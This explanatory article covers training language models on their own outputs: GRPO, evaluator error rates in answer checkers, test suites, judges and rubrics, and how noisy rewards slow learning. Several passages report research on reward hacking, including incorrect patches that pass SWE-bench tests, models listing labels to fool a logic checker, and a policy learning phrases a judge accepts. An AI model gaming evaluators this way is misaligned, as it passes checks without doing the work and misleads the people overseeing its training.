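# Evaluator reliability and rollout cost as limits on on-policy correction in language model training

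## How a language model is trained on its own outputs

On-policy correction trains a language model on text that the model has just produced. The model answers a prompt, usually several times. A program, another model or a person then judges the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. Developers do this in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on a large body of text, and recent models that reason at length before answering depend heavily on it. How much a model can learn this way depends on whether the judgements are right and on how many new answers the developers can afford to generate.

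Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus what the model has written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one complete output sampled from that distribution for training. If the model is an agent that calls tools or runs code, the rollout is the whole sequence of its actions.

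The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by where the text comes from. Off-policy learning uses text that the current model did not generate, such as human-written answers, a stronger model's solutions or the model's own outputs from an earlier stage. On-policy learning uses rollouts from the current model.

### The training loop

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a cycle of generating, evaluating and updating. A controller picks a batch of prompts, and the model samples a group of rollouts for each one. An evaluator scores every rollout. Software converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group. The optimiser uses the advantages to adjust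 the model's parameters, and the adjusted model generates the next batch of rollouts.

The evaluator can be anything that supplies feedback. For a mathematics problem, it may be a short program that compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it is often a set of tests. Where no program can check the output, developers use a judge or a reward model. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score answers. A reward model is trained to output a numerical score, usually using data on which answers people prefer.

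A common way to compute advantages is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group instead. For a rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

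Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, and the evaluator gives a reward of 1 to two attempts and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight attempts had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would produce no update, however much compute it took to generate.

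In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout is assigned the advantage of the whole rollout. The optimiser raises the probability of each token in the two rewarded attempts, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six. A clumsy step in a successful solution therefore gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. To keep the change small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the model sampled the rollout, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy.

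In the original run, the developers started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked examples. They used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 outputs per question, scored them with a reward model, and updated the language model once after each round of generation. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

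The formula uses only the rewards, not whether an answer is correct, so the evaluator's mistakes directly affect the update. Suppose that one of the two rewarded attempts in the group of eight was a false positive, a wrong output that the evaluator accepted. It gets +1.73, the same as the correct attempt. An error-free evaluator would have given the correct attempt about +2.65 and the wrong one −0.38, so the mistake reinforces a wrong answer and weakens the push toward the correct one. Now suppose instead that both rewarded attempts were correct, but a third attempt was a false negative, a correct output that the evaluator rejected, perhaps because the answer was in an unexpected format. That attempt gets −0.58 instead of +1.29, and the optimiser makes a correct solution less likely.

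An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that it rejects. On a hard problem most outputs are wrong, so even an evaluator with a low false-positive rate can reward many wrong answers. If only 5% of rollouts are correct, an evaluator that accepts all the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones will reward nearly as many wrong answers as right answers.

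### Why use the model's own outputs at all

Developers often collect good answers once and train the model to imitate them, which is simpler than training it on its own outputs. But a model trained this way learns to continue text that people wrote, while at deployment it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake early on, the text it has to continue is unlike the training examples, which don't show it how to recover, so one mistake leads to others.

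Roboticists showed how a learner's errors compound before large language models existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that copies an expert over a task of T steps. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then once it acts for itself, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, and in some problems the excess does grow that fast. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

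DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) first trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations, then lets that policy run and records the situations it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, these labels are added to the dataset, and a new policy is trained on all the data. The process then repeats. Over a task of T steps, the extra cost relative to the expert is bounded by roughly uTε, where ε is the error of the best policy over the situations the learners visited, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over from there. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows almost linearly with T. But if a mistake can't be repaired, u can itself grow with T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

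DAgger is not strictly on-policy because it keeps all its old data, but its central idea, giving feedback on the situations the learner actually reaches, carries over to language models. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer measured how far agents that fix software bugs drift from the expert they learned to imitate, using a text-embedding model to turn the transcripts up to each turn into vectors and comparing the distribution of a student's transcripts with that of the expert's. The gap widened turn by turn, about equally for students of 7 and 32 billion parameters, while transcripts from the expert alone stayed close to one another. This is better evidence that students reach different situations than that they reach worse ones, since a student that fixes the bug by another sound method also moves away from the expert.

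*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a cleaner test of whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then changed the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Models with more errors in their history were less accurate at turn 100, even though each turn was as easy as the first. Using larger models did not reduce the effect, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. Many of these reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, had already been trained with reinforcement learning on their own outputs, so it is unclear how much of their resistance comes from the reasoning and how much from the training.

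The mismatch argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that carefully tuned imitation of teacher outputs matched the accuracy of on-policy distillation when students and teachers began from the same checkpoint, and needed far less computing time.

### What developers attach to a rollout

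The simplest feedback is one number for the whole output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model produces this number. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program produces it by checking the answer or running the code. A preference is coarser feedback. The evaluator picks the better of two rollouts, and training makes that rollout more likely relative to the other. Online preference optimisation trains on these comparisons and collects new ones as the policy changes.

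A single score at the end of a long solution doesn't show which steps deserve credit. In step-level feedback, or process supervision, the evaluator scores individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a model scores every reasoning step in every rollout of the group. The software normalizes these scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

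Critiques are written comments on the model's answers. The model revises its answer in response, or the critique helps decide which answers to keep, and the revised or selected text goes back into training. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback, because a teacher model processes the student's own output and supplies a target for every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution doesn't help from that point because it doesn't contain the mistake, but a teacher that starts from the student's prefix can still show how to continue. They also warn that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a faulty prefix.

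More detailed feedback gives the optimiser more information, but the evaluator also has more chances to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the evaluator of individual steps is weak, dense correction may amplify the wrong local signals.

### Reweighting and importing

All of these forms depend on what the model happens to produce. If the model uses a solution method once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts will miss it 99.2% of the time, and feedback on the other methods cannot reinforce it directly. Zhao and colleagues distinguish policy reshaping, which moves probability among behaviours that the model already shows with some regularity, from support expansion, which makes previously negligible behaviours common enough to matter. They regard on-policy training as mostly reshaping. The exceptions they describe usually involve help during generation, such as hints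 or structured prompts, that leads the model to outputs it would rarely produce unaided.

The main experimental case comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With one attempt, models trained by RLVR beat the base models they came from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models did better. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Training had made good answers more frequent overall but some rare ones even rarer. To check whether the base model had solved problems by lucky guessing, the team examined its reasoning by hand. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems it had solved, 24 had at least one solution with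 valid reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the pattern but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, around one in 10¹⁵. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Most updates are of this kind, so overall pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems. Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did begin to solve some problems it had failed on all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, lowering the probability of the failed attempts, pass@256 ended above the base model's on the harder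 benchmarks.

These gains are evidence against the strict claim that RLVR never adds anything. They are weaker evidence of wholly new ability, because 256 failures do not show that the chance of success was zero. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some of these gains could be very rare behaviour becoming common.

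Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training on grade-school arithmetic. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw does not always occur. Simple classifiers detected planted arithmetic errors from the model's internal activity about equally well throughout training, while clear change appeared at the final answer. This fits the reweighting view, though only for one small model and one easy task. Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics and from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger training runs may do more than reweight.

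Developers often train a model until it can produce a behaviour some of the time, and then refine that behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes an earlier model that reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers trained its successor on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before applying reinforcement learning.

Even when a model can produce good behaviour, the evaluator may misjudge it or fail to measure part of it. Lauffer trained software agents on their own transcripts, keeping only those whose code passed every test, and the 32-billion-parameter agent got worse. The test results were accurate, but they didn't measure how the agent had worked, so training reinforced the pointless file reads and repeated actions in passing transcripts along with the fix.

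The other limit is the computation that rollouts require. Each update changes the policy, so earlier rollouts come from a slightly different model. Song and Zheng point out that scoring old rollouts again updates the feedback but not the text. To see what the current model does, developers have to generate new rollouts token by token, and generation is often the largest part of the time a training step takes. They spend that time whether or not the evaluator scores the new rollouts correctly.

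## The errors that evaluators make

No evaluator directly measures whether an output is good, so every kind sometimes accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones, though rarely equally often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and concluded that which error is more common depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it.

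Studies of these errors often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Precision depends partly on the share of all outputs that are correct, so high precision measured on easy problems may not hold on hard ones.

### Rule checkers and reference answers

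A rule checker extracts the final answer from an output, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the two as text. Others parse the mathematical notation and test whether the two expressions are equal. Either way, the rules cover only the equivalences that their programmers thought of. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometry problem with the reference answer π/4, where the checker rejected 45°. In another problem, the reference answer was the number of ways to choose four objects from n, and the checker rejected the same quantity written as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

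The team tested three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The questions came from four mathematics training sets and one set, WebInstruct-Verified, that covers general science. GPT-4o decided whether each answer really matched the reference, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The checkers had these recall rates:

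| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the four mathematics sets, recall ranges from 0.86 for Verl, which mostly compares strings, to 0.93 for the Hugging Face checker. Verl therefore rejects about one correct mathematics answer in seven. On science questions, all three checkers reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Precision is 0.98 or higher everywhere, so the checkers seldom reward a wrong answer.

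Gupta and Joshi report similar results from two other studies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2026), Cai and colleagues tested a rule checker on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. It rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In *TinyV* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of rejections rather than of correct answers. If 80% of answers are correct and a checker rejects 14% of those and all the wrong ones, about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

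Many evaluator errors come from trivial formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to adjudicate it. Of four checkers, the best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. The two lowest scores came from the same library under two settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

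The four percentages do not cover exactly the same rewrites, because Xin counted each checker only on the forms within its stated scope. Real outputs also do not contain these rewrites in equal proportions. The Hugging Face checker, from the same library, accepted 88% to 95% of correct model answers in the mathematics tests above. Xin's audit is therefore better evidence of how much a setting can matter than of how many correct answers a training run loses.

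Another checker in the audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct rewrites and accepted the rest. Each missing verdict would become a false negative if the training script gave no reward after a failed check. The checker also produced false positives, because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It therefore accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and rejected every one when the reference was smaller. The overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16.0%, but it would be 100% for a developer training a model on counting problems with answers of 10,000 or more.

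All of these tests take the reference answer as correct. When the reference is wrong, even a perfect checker rejects correct outputs and accepts outputs that repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi collected estimates of how common such errors are. They affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample of questions that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

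A wrong reference does the most harm when the model tends to make the same mistake. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) had no reference answers, so it used the model's most common answer to each question. Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of these substitutes were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer seldom matched a wrong substitute, so it usually still received no reward.

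A rule checker also ignores the reasoning before the final answer, so it accepts an output that reaches the right number by invalid steps. Whether this is a false positive depends on whether the developer wants to reward right answers or sound reasoning.

### Tests and proof checkers

A test suite checks whether a model's program gives the expected results on chosen inputs, so a wrong program that handles those inputs correctly will pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

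Larger test suites, however, can reject correct samples. Gupta and Joshi also describe a comparison by Zhang, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), on the programming benchmark MBPP. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those accepted samples were wrong. That would put the original tests' false-positive rate nearer 8%.

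Deliberate attacks produce higher figures. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing bugs in real software projects. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) let an attacker search for patches to these bugs that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These are shares of tasks whose tests have a gap that a deliberate search can find. A model's ordinary mistakes may pass the tests much less often.

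Language models can write extra tests to close such gaps, but in Rajan's audit 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, a fix already known to work. Gupta and Joshi observe that this exchanges false positives for false negatives.

A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter than a set of tests because it verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement in every case, but it cannot verify that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of Lean problems and listed 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, so a model could prove them without solving anything, and others were impossible to prove. The risk of a faulty statement is greater when software also translates the problem into Lean. Gupta and Joshi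 report that one such system, *JURY-RL* (2026), reached a precision of 84.5%.

### Judges and reward models

A judge with access to the reference answer can recognise equivalent answers that no programmer listed. Huang and colleagues tested several small models in this role. On the four mathematics sets, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) had a precision of 0.98 to nearly 1 and a recall of 0.88 to 0.95, about as good as the better rule checkers.

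The team then gave the judges only the answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. On average, about 17% of these were correct. Qwen2.5-7B recovered roughly half of the correct answers, with a precision of 0.84. These figures imply that it accepted between 1% and 4% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for this task recovered 86% of the correct answers, with a precision of 0.90.

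Other judges accept far more. In Cai and colleagues' MATH-500 measurements, the rule checker accepted no wrong answers, but a language model accepted 33.6% of them and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Judges evidently differ too much for either result to represent them all. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless conclude that judges lean towards accepting. They cite *CompassVerifier* (2025), where Liu and colleagues found that most of the outputs on which evaluators disagreed were wrong. Many judges also accept empty or formulaic outputs.

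Evaluators are also less accurate on hard cases. In *VerifyBench* (2026), Yan and colleagues found that accuracy on the difficult items fell by about 20 percentage points for general-purpose models and by 8 for the best systems.

A reward model outputs a number, so a developer who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a threshold. A high threshold produces more false negatives and a low one more false positives. The choice of threshold may partly explain why AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is more prone to false negatives than false positives, unlike most judges. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a test by El Mansouri and colleagues for *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), it accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were made by corrupting correct ones, and real mistakes could be harder to spot.

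Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, may respond to wording as much as to logic. Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reward under Attack*, trained a policy with GRPO against one of these models and then rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. It should have made little difference if the reward model had measured only the validity of the steps.

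### Open-ended work

Medical advice and scientific explanations seldom have a single right answer, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and a judge decides which criteria the output meets. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gupta and Joshi give a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% for medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% respectively for scientific ones. If the panel was right, the weak judge leaned towards accepting, strongly so in science.

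Easy criteria may inflate such averages. In *RubricEval* (2026), Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed items. The judges' accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would give 50%.

Even a perfect judge cannot make up for a rubric that omits important criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with rubrics whose writers had seen a reference answer and another with rubrics whose writers had not. The first policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and the second scored 32.0.

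Judging research proposals is harder still, because experts disagree about what makes a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A language model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

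The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched them on about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so almost none of the models did clearly better than guessing. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

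Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers themselves would match the preferences 77% of the time. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Both figures depend on selecting clear cases. Researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion and without filtering for confidence. So for many pairs of proposals, there is no stable human verdict that would show a judge's choice to be an error.

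Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against it. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

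Lack of effort may also contribute to errors. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest.

An evaluator can also agree with researchers and still be wrong about the research. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing whether evaluators are right. Its agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted their results, and the research team compared the predictions with the outcomes. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them.

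### Why the direction varies

An output that matches a correct reference answer is almost certainly right, but a right output can fail to match. A right program passes any sound test, but a wrong program can pass too. This accounts for most of the difference between answer checkers, which tend to err by rejecting right answers, and human-written tests, which tend to err by accepting wrong programs.

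It also explains why some rule checkers make the opposite error and accept outputs they should reject. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic problems in which the model had to find a general rule explaining how a set of examples was labelled. The checker compared only the labels, so it also accepted an output that listed the labels one by one without giving a rule. Gupta and Joshi point out that the checker was deterministic and judged the labels accurately, but the labels were only a proxy for the rule.

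Language model judges have no built-in tendency to be too lenient or too strict, and their instructions can change which errors they make. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama-3.3-70B approved every research proposal that experts considered sound, but also 94.6% of those they considered unsound. With a harsher prompt, the same model approved only 44.4% of the same unsound proposals, but rejected 25.6% of the sound ones. A developer who knows only that the evaluator is a language model therefore cannot tell which error to expect.

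### How an audit goes out of date

Nearly all of these error rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs. During training the model's outputs keep changing, so an evaluator that was accurate on the first batch may be much less accurate on later ones.

Rule-based checkers can miss more correct answers when they grade stronger models. Huang and colleagues measured the Hugging Face checker's recall on mathematics answers from several models. Recall averaged 0.92 for two models that reason at length, well below its level for weaker models. The researchers attribute the decline to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge.

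A judge that has no reference answer can miss far more errors when the generator is stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026), in which a judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the generator got stronger. This is probably because a strong generator's remaining mistakes are on problems that the judge cannot solve either. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with only 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

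Overall accuracy can hide a decline as large as this. Suppose the judge always accepts 95% of correct outputs. If a weak generator is right 30% of the time and the judge's true-negative rate is 0.68, the judge gives the right verdict on about 76% of outputs. If a strong generator is right 80% of the time and the judge's true-negative rate is 0.17, that figure rises to about 79%. The judge appears slightly better, but its verdicts carry little information for training because it now accepts right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate.

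Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, avoided this problem by always giving the judge one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both from the same model. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Across all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer models' answers.

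On the newer models' answers, judges trained on those answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the older models' answers. So at least part of the decline came from outdated training data, and developers can reduce it by retraining the judge. The retrained judges lost little on the older models' answers, where they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges.

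These three comparisons were between different models, not between one policy before and after training, and none involved reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that evaluators with a reference answer lose accuracy during RLVR.

Training runs provide some direct evidence that other evaluators can also become less accurate as the policy learns. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) found that a step scorer trained in advance lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% as the policy improved. A stronger judge showed no such trend. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) describes experiments in which a policy was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority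 answer. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

These declines may arise partly because the optimiser favours whichever outputs the evaluator overrates, in addition to the change in the policy's outputs during training. An audit of a separate, stronger model's outputs measures only the effect of the change in outputs, so it may underestimate how many errors the evaluator will make in training.

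Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) showed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. Developers also need separate information about correctness, for example from a person who rechecks a sample of fresh rollouts. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

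## Errors the model cannot exploit

A policy can learn to trigger some of an evaluator's errors. For example, if a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, the policy can learn to write that phrase. The policy cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random, regardless of the output. It also has nothing to exploit when a missing test or a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time on one problem, because the output that benefits is not rewarded on other problems. The harm from these two kinds of error depends less on their frequency than on whether the evaluator still accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

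### How random errors change the update

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Take a single prompt, and let s be the probability that a rollout is correct, FP the evaluator's false-positive rate and FN its false-negative rate. The evaluator accepts a correct rollout with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so the share of rollouts it accepts is

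q = s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP.

Each reward is 0 or 1, which makes its standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's formula are close to q and σ, so on average

advantage of a correct rollout = (1 − FN − q) / σ

advantage of a wrong rollout = (FP − q) / σ.

The gap between them is what moves the policy toward correct outputs. When one is subtracted from the other, q cancels:

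gap = (1 − FN − FP) / σ = J / σ.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. It is negative for an evaluator that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones. Then J is 0.7. The evaluator accepts 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of rollouts, and σ is about 0.485. A correct rollout gets an average advantage of +0.865 and a wrong one −0.577, a gap of 1.44. With an error-free evaluator, they would get +1.225 and −0.816, a gap of 2.04. The errors reduce the push toward correct outputs by about 30% but leave its direction unchanged. They are hard to notice because the observed success rate of 38% is close to the true 40%.

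Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for p, the probability of a wrong output (p = 1 − s):

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)².

Here t counts updates and η is the step size. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong outputs become steadily rarer. If J is zero, the policy drifts in no preferred direction. If J is negative, the policy unlearns, and wrong outputs come to dominate. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

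They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as long as training with an error-free evaluator. That rule works best in the middle of the learning curve. Solving the equation for the evaluator in the example shows that it needs about 65% more updates than an error-free evaluator to take the policy from 40% to 90% correct, but about four times as many to take it from 90% to 99%. When nearly every rollout is correct, an error-free evaluator gives nearly every rollout the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the few real failures. If an evaluator still rejects 20% of correct outputs, the standard deviation stays large, and dividing by it does not magnify the real failures as much.

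### What "rate, not fate" assumes

The equation describes the average update from a very large group. With 8 or 16 rollouts, actual updates scatter around this average, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the group size. The updates must also be small and come from fresh rollouts, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Such a penalty makes the policy settle somewhere between the extremes. The policy must solve the problem some of the time at the start. The error rates may change during training, but J must stay above zero.

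Two other assumptions are harder to meet in practice. The derivation treats every prompt as a separate problem, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one changes its behaviour on others. The derivation also assumes that all wrong outputs to a prompt are equally likely to be accepted, whereas a test suite always accepts some wrong programs and always rejects others.

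The same equations give a different end point for such a suite. Rad and colleagues show that among several kinds of rewarded output, GRPO eventually concentrates on the kind that was most common at the start. If the most common accepted program is initially a wrong one, training converges on it, even if the suite rejects nearly all other wrong programs.

The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely. Developers stop after a fixed number of updates, so a model that learns more slowly is less accurate when training ends.

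### Experiments with random flips

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test suite's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with eight rollouts per prompt and 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try. After training, the results were:

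| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy falls as J falls, and the model switches from learning to unlearning near J = 0, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so it is unclear whether all the settings with a positive J would end at the same accuracy. The last row fits the equation less well, because a J of −0.1 should cause a slow decline but the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy may write longer outputs that reach the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J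 further.

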